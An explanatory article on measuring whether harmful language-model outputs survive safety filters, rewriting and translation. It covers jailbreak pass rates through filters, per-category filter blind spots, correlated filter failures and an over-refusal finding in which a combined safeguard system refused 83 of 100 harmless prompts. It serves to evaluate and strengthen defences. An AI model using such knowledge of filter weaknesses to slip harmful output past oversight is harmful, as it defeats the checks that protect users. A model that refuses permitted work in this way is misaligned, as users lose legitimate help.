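# Whether harmful language model outputs survive filtering, paraphrase and post-processing

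## What does it mean for harmful output to survive a pipeline?

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a prompt from a person or another program. Other software often processes this text before anyone uses it. A classifier may check it for harmful content, and other programs may rewrite, shorten or translate it, or fit it into a web page. A pipeline is the ordered series of steps from the prompt to the text that a person or program finally receives, and each step is called a stage.

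Language models sometimes produce text that insults, threatens, encourages self-harm or helps with a crime. Researchers have mostly measured how often a model does this on its own, but what reaches users also depends on what later stages remove, leave or alter. One way to measure their effect is to pass harmful outputs through the stages in order and check how much harm remains after each one. "Staged degradation test" describes this procedure but is not the name of an established benchmark. The designs come from separate lines of work on content moderation, attacks against models, the memory of AI agents, and training data. A paper with a similar-sounding title, *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), concerns a different problem. Its experiment damages the evidence supplied to a multi-stage pipeline, then records whether each stage's output still has a valid format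 and still meets a criterion that depends on the evidence. After lossy compression of the evidence, 51 of 60 outputs at the decision stage had a valid format, but none met the criterion. Similarly, a text can pass an automatic check while its content is still harmful.

### From prompt to reader

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the early stages of the pipeline in its Azure OpenAI service. The service runs classifiers, which are programs that sort items into classes, on the prompt and again on the model's response. These classifiers grade text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. The grade at which the service intervenes is called the threshold, and it is medium by default, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. A classifier that blocks or flags text based on such a threshold is called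 a filter.

When the input filter catches a prompt, the calling program receives an error. Otherwise the model writes a response, and the output filter checks it. If the output filter catches the response, the calling program normally receives no text, only a code giving the reason. Microsoft also lists blocklists and "prompt transformation" among the default safeguards, so the text that enters the model may differ from what the user typed.

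A system that flags a response doesn't always block it. *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that mask or replace the offending words, generate a new response, or refuse. Masking suits a response that is fine except for a leaked phone number, for example. Regeneration suits text that is harmful throughout, though it is slower and may take several attempts. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a pipeline that regenerates flagged responses. A rewriting model writes a replacement meant to be safe, and the same filter checks it once. If the filter flags the replacement, the system blocks it.

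Other stages have no safety purpose but can still change the harm by accident. A program may turn the response into a list, cut it to fit a message, or translate it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual safety classifier, checks machine translations of harmful prompts for ones that soften the request or reduce it to a summary. Sometimes the translating model refuses. In one case it refused in Swahili, and a detector that searched for English phrases let the refusal through as a translation.

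In the simplest case, a person reads the output. The output may also go to another program that parses it or acts on it. Hu and colleagues point out that in an agentic system, one that takes actions through software tools, a filter on the response may run only after the action has happened. Some agents store transcripts or summaries of past conversations as memory and reload them as context for later ones. Developers can also collect outputs into a training set for another model. Harmful text in memory or training data may have an effect long after the conversation ended, even if no person ever reads it.

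### Why a score for the bare model does not settle the matter

Safety testers often measure the attack success rate. They take a list of harmful goals, send the model a prompt designed to achieve each one, and have a judge label each response as harmful or not. The judge is a person or a model, and is separate from the product's filter. The attack success rate is the share of goals for which the judge labels the response harmful. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safety training.

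Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, objected that such scores leave out the filters on either side of the model. They count a jailbreak as successful only if the input filter passes the prompt, the output filter passes the response, and the judge rates the response harmful. TAP, an automated attack that refines its prompts by searching through variants, succeeded 98% of the time against Mistral-7B, a small open model, with no filter in place. With Meta's Llama Guard classifier filtering both prompts and responses, only 8% of the attempts went unflagged. The attack's success rate through the whole pipeline was at most 8%, since some of the unflagged responses may have been harmless.

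The ceiling is sometimes too high to be informative. With a different attack on Llama-2-7B, 81% of attempts passed OpenAI's filter, but the judge had found only 19% of the responses harmful, so most of what passed was not harmful. The figure for TAP is encouraging, but Xin and colleagues note that jailbreak attacks are typically designed to defeat only the model's own safety training, not filters. An attacker who designed prompts with the filter in mind might do better.

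What users receive also depends on the safeguards and instructions that a product adds to the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations with identical weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, relaxes some of them. No single score can describe what both groups receive, and Anthropic notes which configuration it tested in each evaluation. It uses Mythos 5.1 to assess underlying capability and Fable 5.1 to assess what general users experience. On claude.ai, the model handled harmful requests better when safety instructions were included in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages.

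The answer does not always come from the model the user selected. An Anthropic help page describes a setting that switches to another model when a safeguard flags a message; with the setting off, the conversation pauses instead. A tester who scored only the first model would not measure the second model's answer.

Safeguards can also fail to run. According to Microsoft, if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the only sign is an error message in the returned data. In streaming mode, where the response appears piece by piece, the service keeps sending segments until it detects harmful content, so a reader may already have received the start of a response that the filter then stops.

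### Thresholds and errors

A false negative is harmful text that the filter passes, and a false positive is harmless text that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Counting either error requires comparing the filter's labels with a judge's.

Xin and colleagues measured how often classifiers miss harmful requests and how often they flag harmless ones, using requests without jailbreaks, half harmful and half harmless. Llama Guard caught 96% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. PromptGuard, another Meta classifier, flagged every request. One wrongly flagged request was for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved over the last few decades.

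Because most real traffic is harmless, a false positive rate of 6% can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. If 100 requests in 10,000 were harmful, Llama Guard, at its reported rates, would flag 96 of them correctly and 594 harmless requests wrongly. An operator who couldn't tolerate that many wrong flags would raise the threshold and accept missing more harmful requests.

Studies also define their terms differently. Hu and colleagues count an end-to-end false positive whenever a harmless prompt leads to a block, even if the blocked response was harmful. For the customer, that is a failed request, but the response filter would have made no mistake in the ordinary sense.

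### Three senses of survival

When a rewrite or summary changes a harmful output, whether the harm survives depends on what counts as a sign of harm. It survives for a detector if an automatic classifier still flags the text. It survives for a reader if someone who knows the language and the subject still finds the text harmful. It survives in effect if the text still leads a person or a model to act differently than they would have if given a harmless text instead.

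Detection is the easiest of these to measure, but an undetected response is easily mistaken for a safe one. Hu and colleagues write that checking a rewritten response with the deployed filter guarantees "consistency with the deployed filter, not ground-truth safety". Their human annotators found 46 harmful responses in 1,250 test conversations, and the filter missed 30 of them at its medium threshold. A test that relied on the filter's labels would have recorded those 30 as harmless from the start. The annotators wrote the prompts by hand and deliberately included many harmful ones, so the proportion may differ in ordinary traffic.

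A rewrite can hide harmful content from a detector while leaving it clear to a reader. Suppose an office chatbot drafts the message "Dana is a greedy little thief who robs the tea fund," and a rewriting stage turns it into "We would all be grateful if Dana returned the money she has been taking from the tea fund." A classifier trained on abusive language would probably give the new version a very low score, but a colleague who reads it is still told that Dana steals. If the accusation is false, the polite version may do her even more damage because it sounds considered.

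Suppose an assistant keeps notes on two neighbours, Tom and Irene, who have been trading insults over a hedge. Its note reads, "Tom and Irene disagree about the hedge. Tom believes she cut it to spite him, and she has not apologised." The note leaves out the insults, and a careful reader would find little to object to. The next day Tom asks the assistant to draft a message to Irene about the bins. Using the note, the assistant writes a curt message that brings up the missing apology, and the quarrel continues. To detect the note's effect, one would have to give the assistant the same request with a note from a calm conversation and compare the two messages. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* and found that summaries a toxicity classifier scored as clean could still make later messages more hostile.

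Other outputs can also survive in one sense but not in another. A news report that quotes a threat can trigger a detector without harming anyone. A bad translation of dangerous instructions might still alarm a reader but be useless to anyone who tried to follow them.

Survival in effect is probably the closest to what people worry about, but it is the hardest to measure because it requires a comparison condition and, for human readers, an experiment on people. A good reader's judgement is a reasonable substitute. However, models often do the reading in large tests, and they can fail badly outside the languages they handle well. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that, in a pilot with Amharic, the model that checked translations of harmful prompts rejected 29 of 30 that manual review and a second automatic check had confirmed as accurate. Researchers who trusted this model would have concluded that translation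 had removed or distorted the harm, when nearly all of it was still there.

### Paraphrasing the prompt and paraphrasing the output

A paraphrase restates a text in other words while keeping its meaning. In much of the research on language models, the paraphrased text is the prompt. Kumar and Mishra's survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), treats rewording as a variation of the input to which a robust model should respond consistently. *Say It Another Way* (2025) applies the idea to audits of bias and general knowledge, using automatic paraphrases that must pass quality checks before they go to the model.

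Paraphrasing the prompt can also serve as a defence. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes experiments in which ChatGPT paraphrased each attacking prompt before the target model received it. ChatGPT sometimes identified a request as harmful and refused to paraphrase it, which was an unplanned benefit. Paraphrasing did not cause any previously unsuccessful attack to succeed, but it led to some loss of quality when applied to harmless prompts.

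Studies that paraphrase harmful requests test whether the model will refuse. Output paraphrasing happens later, when another stage rewords existing harmful text. Results for one do not carry over to the other. Even if a model refused every rewording of a dangerous request, that would not show whether a filter can recognise a reworded dangerous answer. A low attack success rate after prompt paraphrase means that the model seldom wrote anything harmful, but a low detection rate after output paraphrase could mean either that the rewording removed the harm or that the harm is intact and the detector no longer recognises it.

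## How is a staged degradation test built?

A staged degradation test needs a fixed set of texts that a model has already written. The tester saves a copy of each text after every stage, and a judge labels each copy as harmful or harmless. Because the harmful text exists before the first stage, the tester can't mistake a refusal by the model for the effect of a filter or a rewrite.

### Collecting the texts

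Harmful outputs are harder to collect than harmful prompts because current models refuse most dangerous requests. Hu and colleagues obtained 46 from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 with the external filter switched off, and a survival rate based on so few texts would be imprecise. A model with weaker safety training produces more harmful text. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They deliberately chose a model with weak safety training because it is impossible to tell whether two safeguards fail together if they hardly ever fail. The drawback is that harmful text from such a model may not resemble the harmful text that a commercial product produces.

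The set also needs harmless texts, to show how often a filter blocks them and whether a rewrite ever makes one harmful. They should cover the same subjects as the harmful texts. If all the harmful texts mention poison and all the harmless ones are about cookery, a filter that reacts to the word "poison" will look very accurate. Xin and colleagues removed near-duplicates from several public lists of harmful prompts and paired each of the remaining 417 with a harmless prompt on the same topic. A test of outputs could pair a text urging someone to poison a neighbour's dog with a vet's advice on treating a poisoned dog.

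### Saving every version

A tester who keeps only the final text can't tell which stage removed the harm. Text can also stop being harmful because a stage has ruined it. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that some weak translation models produced repetitive loops in languages they handled poorly, and that other translations consisted only of "None" or "N/A". A judge would correctly label such text harmless, and the test would count it as harm removed by translation. It is better to count broken texts separately.

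Saving the text also ensures that every system under test receives the same wording. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes an experiment that produced each rewording of a harmful request once and sent it verbatim to every model. A separate check compared each rewording with the original to see whether the intent had survived. The experiment reworded prompts, but reworded outputs need the same check.

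People testing a commercial chatbot from outside usually see only the final reply. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, proposed the Four-Checkpoint Framework for such tests. It classifies safety mechanisms by whether they act on the input or the output, and by whether they react to literal wording or intent. The researchers aimed test prompts at each of the four combinations and inferred from the replies which one had failed. This inference is indirect because a provider may not have a separate component at each checkpoint.

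A tester who has the saved texts can see directly whether the failure was at the input or the output. The distinction between wording and intent can then help explain the failure. If an output filter catches the message that calls Dana a greedy little thief but passes the polite version of the same accusation, it has failed to detect the intent.

### Keeping the judge apart from the filter

Hu and colleagues give each text a filter label, which determines whether the system blocks it, and a harm label, which determines how the outcome counts in the results. In their main experiment, two annotators independently assigned harm labels to 571 of the conversations and settled their disagreements with help from two other reviewers. One of the annotators then labelled the rest.

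A model used as a judge makes errors and sometimes returns no usable answer. In a second experiment with automatic judges, Hu and colleagues counted every missing harm label as harmful, so that a failed call could not make the system look safer.

Testers also need a rule for outcomes that are neither a pass nor a block. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that an AI agent's proposed action must pass before it runs. One was a set of 174 pattern-matching rules, and four others were language models that judged the action. Each could allow an action, block it, warn, or refer it to a human. One model referred 47 of the 560 actions that it should have blocked. Its miss rate on these actions was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Changing how referrals were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The right count depends on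 whether a human reviewer is available, so the tester should settle the rule before seeing the results.

### Using the same items in every arm

If the arms of a test (the versions of the pipeline being compared) receive different texts, a difference in the results may come from the texts. A change of model can cause the same confusion. In Yang's experiment, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches for one judge with a different model version from the one requested. Most of these substitutions were visible only in a field recording which model had replied, and they were mainly in one of the three collections of actions. Without that field, a difference between model versions could have looked like a difference between collections.

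One arm of the test should have no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same 800 attack prompts against each safeguard, and two of them produced identical results because neither had blocked a single prompt. Both had passed on the model's own responses. Comparison with the unprotected model made this obvious. Without it, the match might have looked like a shared weakness.

### Five designs

The simplest design is to judge each text before and after a single stage. This is enough to choose between two translation programs, for instance. But a stage may behave differently inside a pipeline. A rewriting stage that follows a filter receives only the harmful texts the filter missed, and these may be subtler and harder to clean up than the ones in the test set.

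In a cumulative sequence, the texts pass through all the stages in their usual order, and the judge labels them after each one. The results show how much harm remains at the end and which stages removed the rest. They don't show how much the pipeline depends on any one stage. If a filter removes 150 harmful texts, a later rewrite might have made many of them harmless anyway.

A tester can find out what a stage contributes by removing or moving it and running the texts again. Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule-based check. Tested alone, the check's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. But when Yang combined the check with any three of the four models, the new rules caught nothing that would otherwise have got through. The order of the stages can also matter. Wang and colleagues found that removing toxic content before an agent summarised a conversation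 greatly reduced its hidden effect on later messages, while cleaning the finished summary could leave that effect in place.

These three designs look for harm in the text itself. Testing whether harm survives in its effects requires paired runs that differ only in whether the source was harmful. Wang and colleagues ran conversations between agents from 200 starting posts, once with a hostile first agent and once with a constructive one, keeping the starting post, speaker order and random settings the same. They compared the toxicity of the other agents' messages. They excluded the first agent's messages because those were hostile by design and would have produced a difference even if no other agent had reacted to them. Their sub-threshold propagation gap applies this kind of comparison to cases where the filter classified the stored summary as clean. Paired runs are good evidence that the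 hostile source caused the difference, but they don't identify which words in the summary were responsible.

The fifth design trains a model on the processed text and then tests the model. It can detect harm that passes into a new model from text that looks clean. For example, *DataShield* (2026) took samples of 10,000 ordinary instruction examples from public datasets, discarded the 20% that a scoring method rated most likely to weaken a model's safety, and trained on the rest. In one setting, attacks then succeeded against the trained Llama 3 model 60.00% of the time, up from 12.75% before training.

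That comparison can't show whether the filter missed dangerous examples or whether almost any further training would have weakened the model's refusals. Separating the two requires another copy of the model, trained in the same way on matched text from a harmless source. The design takes a lot of compute because every arm needs its own training run.

### Counting what survives

Let h₀ be the number of texts the judge labels harmful at the start, and hₖ the number of those texts that are still in the pipeline and still harmful after stage k.

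Survival rate after stage k = hₖ / h₀

Conditional survival at stage k = hₖ / hₖ₋₁

The conditional rate covers only the harmful texts that reached the stage. Multiplying these rates gives the overall survival rate, because the intermediate counts cancel:

(h₁ / h₀) × (h₂ / h₁) × … × (hₖ / hₖ₋₁) = hₖ / h₀

A conditional rate can occasionally exceed 100%. For example, a bad translation might garble a threat, and a later correction stage might restore it. The tester would have to follow individual texts to notice the restoration.

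Hu and colleagues use two further measures that describe what users receive. A turn is one prompt and its outcome, either a response or a block.

Harmful exposure = harmful responses shown / all incoming turns

Harmful-response rate = harmful responses shown / all responses shown

An invented example shows how the measures differ. A model answers 1,000 prompts, and 200 of its responses are harmful. A filter blocks 150 of these and 40 harmless responses, which leaves 810 responses, 50 of them harmful. A paraphrasing stage then rewords all 810. Afterwards, 40 of the 50 harmful responses are still harmful, and the rewording has made 4 harmless responses harmful.

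| | Before the filter | After the filter | After the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts remaining | 1,000 | 810 | 810 |
| Originally harmful and still harmful | 200 | 50 | 40 |
| Newly harmful | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Survival rate | 100% | 25% | 20% |
| Harmful exposure if the text were shown now | 20% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Harmful-response rate if the text were shown now | 20% | 6.2% | 5.4% |

The conditional survival rates are 25% at the filter and 80% at the paraphrase, and their product is 20%. The 4 newly harmful texts count towards exposure, because users would see them, but not towards survival. Adding them to the 40 survivors would give 22% and hide that the paraphrase removed the harm from ten texts and introduced it into four. The rate of introduced harm is 4 out of the 760 harmless texts that reached the paraphrase, or about 0.5%.

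If the filter were also the judge, the measured survival rate after filtering would be zero, because the filter would already have blocked every text it flagged. The 50 harmful texts it missed would still be on their way to users.

The harmful-response rate can also mislead, because blocking changes its denominator. If the filter in the example had blocked another 200 harmless responses, the rate after filtering would have risen from 6.2% to 8.2% (50 out of 610), although users would have seen the same harmful texts. If it had blocked 10 more harmful responses instead, the rate would have fallen to 5.0% (40 out of 800). In general, blocking more responses lowers the rate if the share of harmful texts among them is larger than among the responses currently shown, and raises it if the share is smaller.

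In a real case reported by Hu and colleagues, the 30 harmful responses that the filter missed reached users whether the system blocked flagged responses or rewrote them. These made up 2.65% of the 1,130 responses shown with blocking and 2.41% of the 1,247 shown with rewriting, while exposure was 2.40% in both arms. The researchers therefore use exposure as their main measure of safety. But a system that blocks everything has an exposure of zero, so a tester should also report the number of harmless responses blocked, which in the example is 40 out of 800, or 5%.

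### Why separately measured rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose that two filters each miss 10% of harmful texts. If their errors are independent, they both miss only 1% of the texts. If they miss exactly the same texts, the second filter adds nothing, and 10% still get through. The general formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed apply to safeguards, is:

Joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

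Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are independent. For two filters that each miss 10%, the rate at which both miss is 1% plus 9% times ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives 5.5%, more than five times the 1% rate for independent misses.

Yang's measurements include a pair close to this example. Two of the model judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but both missed 29 actions, or 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. The rule-based check missed 13.4% of the actions on its own, but it and one of these judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. This is plausible because the rules match patterns in the text while the models interpret it, so they are likely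 to miss different actions.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

Equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two models are worth about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one model about 2.1. Yang is careful to add that the data don't prove the rules and the models independent, and that nobody was trying to defeat both at once. Independence is also of little use if a layer is weak. In a collection of actions from areas that the rules were not written for, the rule-based check missed 46 of 87.

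Some of the overlap arises because certain texts are hard for any filter. Yang estimated that this explains 32% to 62% of the models' joint failure, depending on how difficulty was measured and whether referrals counted as misses. If the difficulty of the texts is the main problem, adding a judge from another company won't help operators much. In Yang's data, excluding pairs with poorly documented model versions, pairs of judges from different companies did little better than pairs from the same company.

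Language can also cause filters to fail together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu written in another script. If the classifier that checks prompts can't parse this text, the one that checks responses probably can't either, so multiplying their miss rates measured in English would greatly understate how much gets through.

A filter used at two points in a pipeline may also make related errors. In Xin and colleagues' TAP attacks on Mistral-7B, Llama Guard flagged 87% of the prompts and 69% of the responses. If the errors were independent, multiplying the miss rates (13% and 31%) would give the share of attacks that went unflagged at both points. That product is about 4%, half of the actual 8%.

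Even a calculation that allows for overlap can be wrong, because the stages in a pipeline affect one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards one at a time and found that all six failed on 47% of the harmful goals. When they attacked the six as a single system, 57% of the attempts succeeded. The best safeguard alone had let through 65%, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as the separate measurements implied.

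The assembled system also refused harmless prompts more often. With a seventh safeguard added, the complete system refused 83 of the 100 harmless prompts, while 60 were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone. The other 23 were prompts that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its reply, so their effects don't simply add up, and the whole pipeline has to be tested to know what it does.

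### Comparing arms and measuring rare failures

When two arms process the same texts, most texts usually have the same outcome in both, so they don't help show which arm is safer. McNemar's test uses only the texts whose outcomes differ. Suppose 12 texts end up harmful only under filter A and 3 only under filter B. If the filters were equally safe, each of these 15 texts would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the result is modest evidence that B is safer.

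The test can't show that two arms are equivalent. It gives a p-value of 1 both when the arms fail on exactly the same texts and when each fails on 10 texts that the other handles correctly. In the second case, switching filters would change who gets hurt. Hu and colleagues therefore report how many texts had different outcomes under blocking and rewriting. The number was zero, but they warn that even this doesn't establish equivalence.

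Alotaibi and Ahmed used McNemar's test for the gap between 47% and 57%. They ran their attacks three times on the same 100 harmful goals and pooled the results into 300 pairs (p = 0.0018), because picking the smallest of three separate p-values would have made a false positive about three times as likely. However, 300 attempts at 100 goals probably provide less information than attempts at 300 different goals would.

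Harm that survives several stages is often rare, and then the estimate is very uncertain. The usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of texts. It works badly for small counts. For the 4 newly harmful texts among 760 in the invented example, it gives a range from 0.01% to 1.0%, and with 3 such texts the lower limit would fall below zero. The Wilson interval, which Hu and colleagues use, avoids this:

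(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the same 4 texts, the interval runs from 0.2% to 1.3%, so the true rate of introduced harm could be less than half the observed rate or more than twice as high. Hu and colleagues counted 30 harmful responses in 1,250 turns, an exposure of 2.40%, with an interval from 1.69% to 3.41%.

If a test finds no failures, the true failure rate may still be above zero. When a pipeline fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. A test with no failures in 1,000 texts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or up to 3,000 harmful responses a day for a service that sends a million. In one of Yang's collections, the rules combined with each model missed none of 129 dangerous actions. This gives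 an upper bound of about 2.3%, and Yang reports such results only as bounds.

The 3/n rule applies only if the texts are independent samples of what the pipeline will face. If the 1,000 texts are 20 paraphrases each of 50 originals, the effective sample size may be closer to 50, and the bound closer to 6%. The bound is also a poor guide to the risk from attackers, who look for texts that fail instead of sampling at random.

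## How much harmful output gets past safety filters?

In published tests, safety filters have missed between under 5% and 82% of the harmful responses they checked. The miss rate depends on both the filter and the responses. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 78% of a small model's responses to one jailbreak and only 34% of its responses to another, though a judge rated more than 90% of both sets harmful. Results also depend on whether the filter reads the user's request together with the response.

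### Openly harmful responses

Filters catch harmful responses most easily when nobody has tried to disguise them. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 23 filters on undisguised responses, using 1,300 pairs of a request and a response. The response is harmful in 1,000 pairs, 100 for each of ten categories, such as weapons, self-harm and invasion of privacy. The other 300 pairs are harmless. Some of the filters were classifiers built for moderation, and others were general-purpose models with a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless.

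The median filter missed 8.7% of the harmful responses. A selection shows the range:

| Filter | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B (general-purpose) | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (general-purpose) | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Lakera Guard | 6.1% | 14.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 30.1% | 0.7% |
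| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.0% | 0.0% |

The rates behind these averages vary widely by kind of harm. Llama Guard 4 caught 95% of the responses about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but only 43% of those about plagiarism, fake credentials and spam. OpenAI's service caught 93% of the responses about physical harm and 32% of those about scams and manipulation. ShieldGemma, a small Google classifier, caught 57% of the responses about physical harm and none of those about hacking or privacy.

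Some of these misses are probably disagreements about what counts as harmful. A company that doesn't regard help with plagiarism as a safety problem has no reason to train its filter to catch such help. Qwen3Guard has a separate label for controversial text. It misses 4.2% of the harmful responses in strict mode, which counts controversial text as harmful, and 11.2% when that text is counted as harmless.

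The benchmark results also support checking responses as well as requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 92% of the harmful responses but only 65% of the harmful requests in a companion set. Leaving out hate speech, which appears only in the request set, hardly changes the 65% figure. A request can be ambiguous even when a full answer to it is clearly harmful.

Real miss rates could be higher because an uncensored Mistral model wrote the responses, and a filter from the same model family may recognise its style. The team had already suspected this problem with its requests. In an early run on those, Ministral 3B, another Mistral model, scored about 97%, well ahead of the other filters. The researchers then had an unrelated model paraphrase the machine-written requests, and Ministral's score fell to 94% while the other filters' scores barely moved.

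Waibl and colleagues then paraphrased the responses too, with instructions to reword each sentence and keep the intent. They remark that this "stripped hedges that the generator had retained". The paraphraser had no safety purpose, but it made some of the text more harmful. They noticed this while preparing the data and did not measure it, and one author checked only 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs. Still, it suggests that the test is a little easy, since an unhedged harmful answer is probably easier for a filter to recognise than the more cautious answer a commercial assistant might give.

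The false positive rates also make the filters look better than they are, because the harmless pairs are everyday requests with no borderline cases. Even for a filter that flagged none of the 300, the 95% interval for the true rate extends to 1.3%. The filters in Xin and colleagues' study did worse on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects.

### Responses to jailbreaks

Xin and colleagues write the pipeline as

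Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

where P is the prompt. The inner filter checks the prompt and the outer one checks the response. The researchers tried ten jailbreaks on five small open models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, though not every jailbreak on every model. GPT-4 was the judge.

The researchers compared six filters. OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard are classifiers for harmful text in general. PromptGuard and a related filter, InjecGuard, are designed to detect attacks in prompts. GradSafe checks prompts by calculating how they would alter a model in training. The sixth filter was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Every filter except GradSafe checked both the prompt and the response.

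For every combination, the paper gives the share of prompts flagged, the share of responses flagged, and a pass rate. The pass rate is the share of attempts in which neither the prompt nor the response was flagged, including those where the judge did not find the response harmful.

Adding a filter can appear to make a model less safe because the pass rate includes harmless replies. The PAIR attack got harmful responses from Llama-2-7B in 25% of attempts with no filter, but its pass rate with OpenAI's filter was 41%. Since a filter can't create harmful responses, at least 16 of those 41 percentage points must be harmless replies. Harmful responses that passed the filter could make up anywhere from zero to 25% of attempts.

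The paper's figures can often give a tighter answer. If a is the attack success rate without a filter and u is the pass rate, then

max(0, a + u − 1) ≤ share both harmful and unflagged ≤ min(a, u)

The lower limit applies because two groups that together make up more than 100% of the attempts must overlap. When an attack nearly always succeeds against the bare model, the limits are close together. Three attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 94% to 98% of the time, which gives these ranges for harmful responses that got past both checks:

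| Filter on prompts and responses | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 55–57% | 47–53% | 53–55% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 35–37% | 12–18% | 26–28% |
| Llama Guard | 11–13% | 3–9% | 6–8% |
| o3 | 3–5% | 0% | 0–1% |

So the upper bound of 8% for TAP with Llama Guard was close to the true figure. The same attack still succeeded more than a quarter of the time with OpenAI's filter.

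The judge rated 98% of Mistral's responses to the TAP attack harmful. OpenAI's output filter on its own flagged 34% of the responses, so it missed about two thirds of the harmful ones. Llama Guard alone missed about 30%, and o3 alone missed 3% to 5%.

Adding an output filter to an input filter doesn't always help much. OpenAI's filter flagged 71% of the TAP prompts, and checking the responses too raised the share of attempts caught by only about one percentage point. But o3 flagged 23% of the AutoDAN prompts and 86% of the responses to them, and only 5% of attempts got past both checks. Presumably the AutoDAN prompts disguised their purpose, while the responses were openly harmful.

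Some of the paper's results for the commercial models are inconsistent. OpenAI's filter flagged 57% of the PAIR prompts for GPT-4 Turbo, so at most 43% of attempts could have gone unflagged, but the paper gives a pass rate of 50%. The Mistral results in the table above don't have this problem.

### Does some filter catch every attack?

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every jailbreak they tried can be detected by at least one of their filters. Their results support this, but the conclusion depends on picking the best filter for each attack after seeing the results. Operators can't do that, because they have to install filters before knowing which attacks will come.

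An operator who blocked anything that any of the six filters flagged would block every harmless prompt in the study, because PromptGuard flagged all of them. The other five wrongly flagged 5%, 6%, 6%, 12% and 14% of the harmless prompts. Together, those five would flag 14% if their mistakes overlapped completely and 43% if they never overlapped.

The claim holds up better for o3 alone. In every combination of attack and model, o3 left at most 9% of attempts unflagged. It also had the highest false positive rate of those five filters, at 14%, though the rate may be lower in ordinary use. The harmless prompts included a request for a poem about the Holocaust, and most people's questions don't involve such sensitive topics. Speed and price are clearer drawbacks. Checking one sample with o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent, while Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds. Xin and colleagues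 suggest o3 for critical uses and cheaper filters for routine ones.

Filters that look for signs of an attack can also appear better than they are. Waibl and colleagues added jailbreak language to both harmful and harmless requests. Lakera Guard flagged 95.3% of the harmful ones and 81.9% of the harmless ones, so it was mostly detecting the jailbreak language. The median false positive rate on the harmless requests was 50.4% for dedicated attack detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. Xin and colleagues measured false positives only on plain prompts, which can't reveal this weakness.

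### What the filter reads along with the response

Most output filters can read the user's request as well as the response, which can change whether they flag the response. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied models that read a web page before they answer. Eight open models received harmful requests from a public benchmark, some with a relevant web page and some without. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. In one experiment, Llama Guard 3 then read each request and response, and a flagged response counted as a refusal.

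| How the model received the page | Harmful before filter | Harmful after filter | Survival rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 24.6% | 3.6% | 15% | 7–9% |
| Pasted into the prompt | 37.9% | 5.0% | 13% | 14–18% |
| Fetched after the harmful request | 46.4% | 5.1% | 11% | 21–25% |
| Fetched one turn before the request | 38.1% | 4.3% | 11% | 15–19% |

The survival rates are the third column divided by the second. The rate was lowest when the model fetched the page after the harmful request. But this arrangement also produced the most harmful text before filtering, so users would still have seen more of it than with no page. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the filter missed most of the harmful responses, but exposure was only 2.40% because there were few of them.

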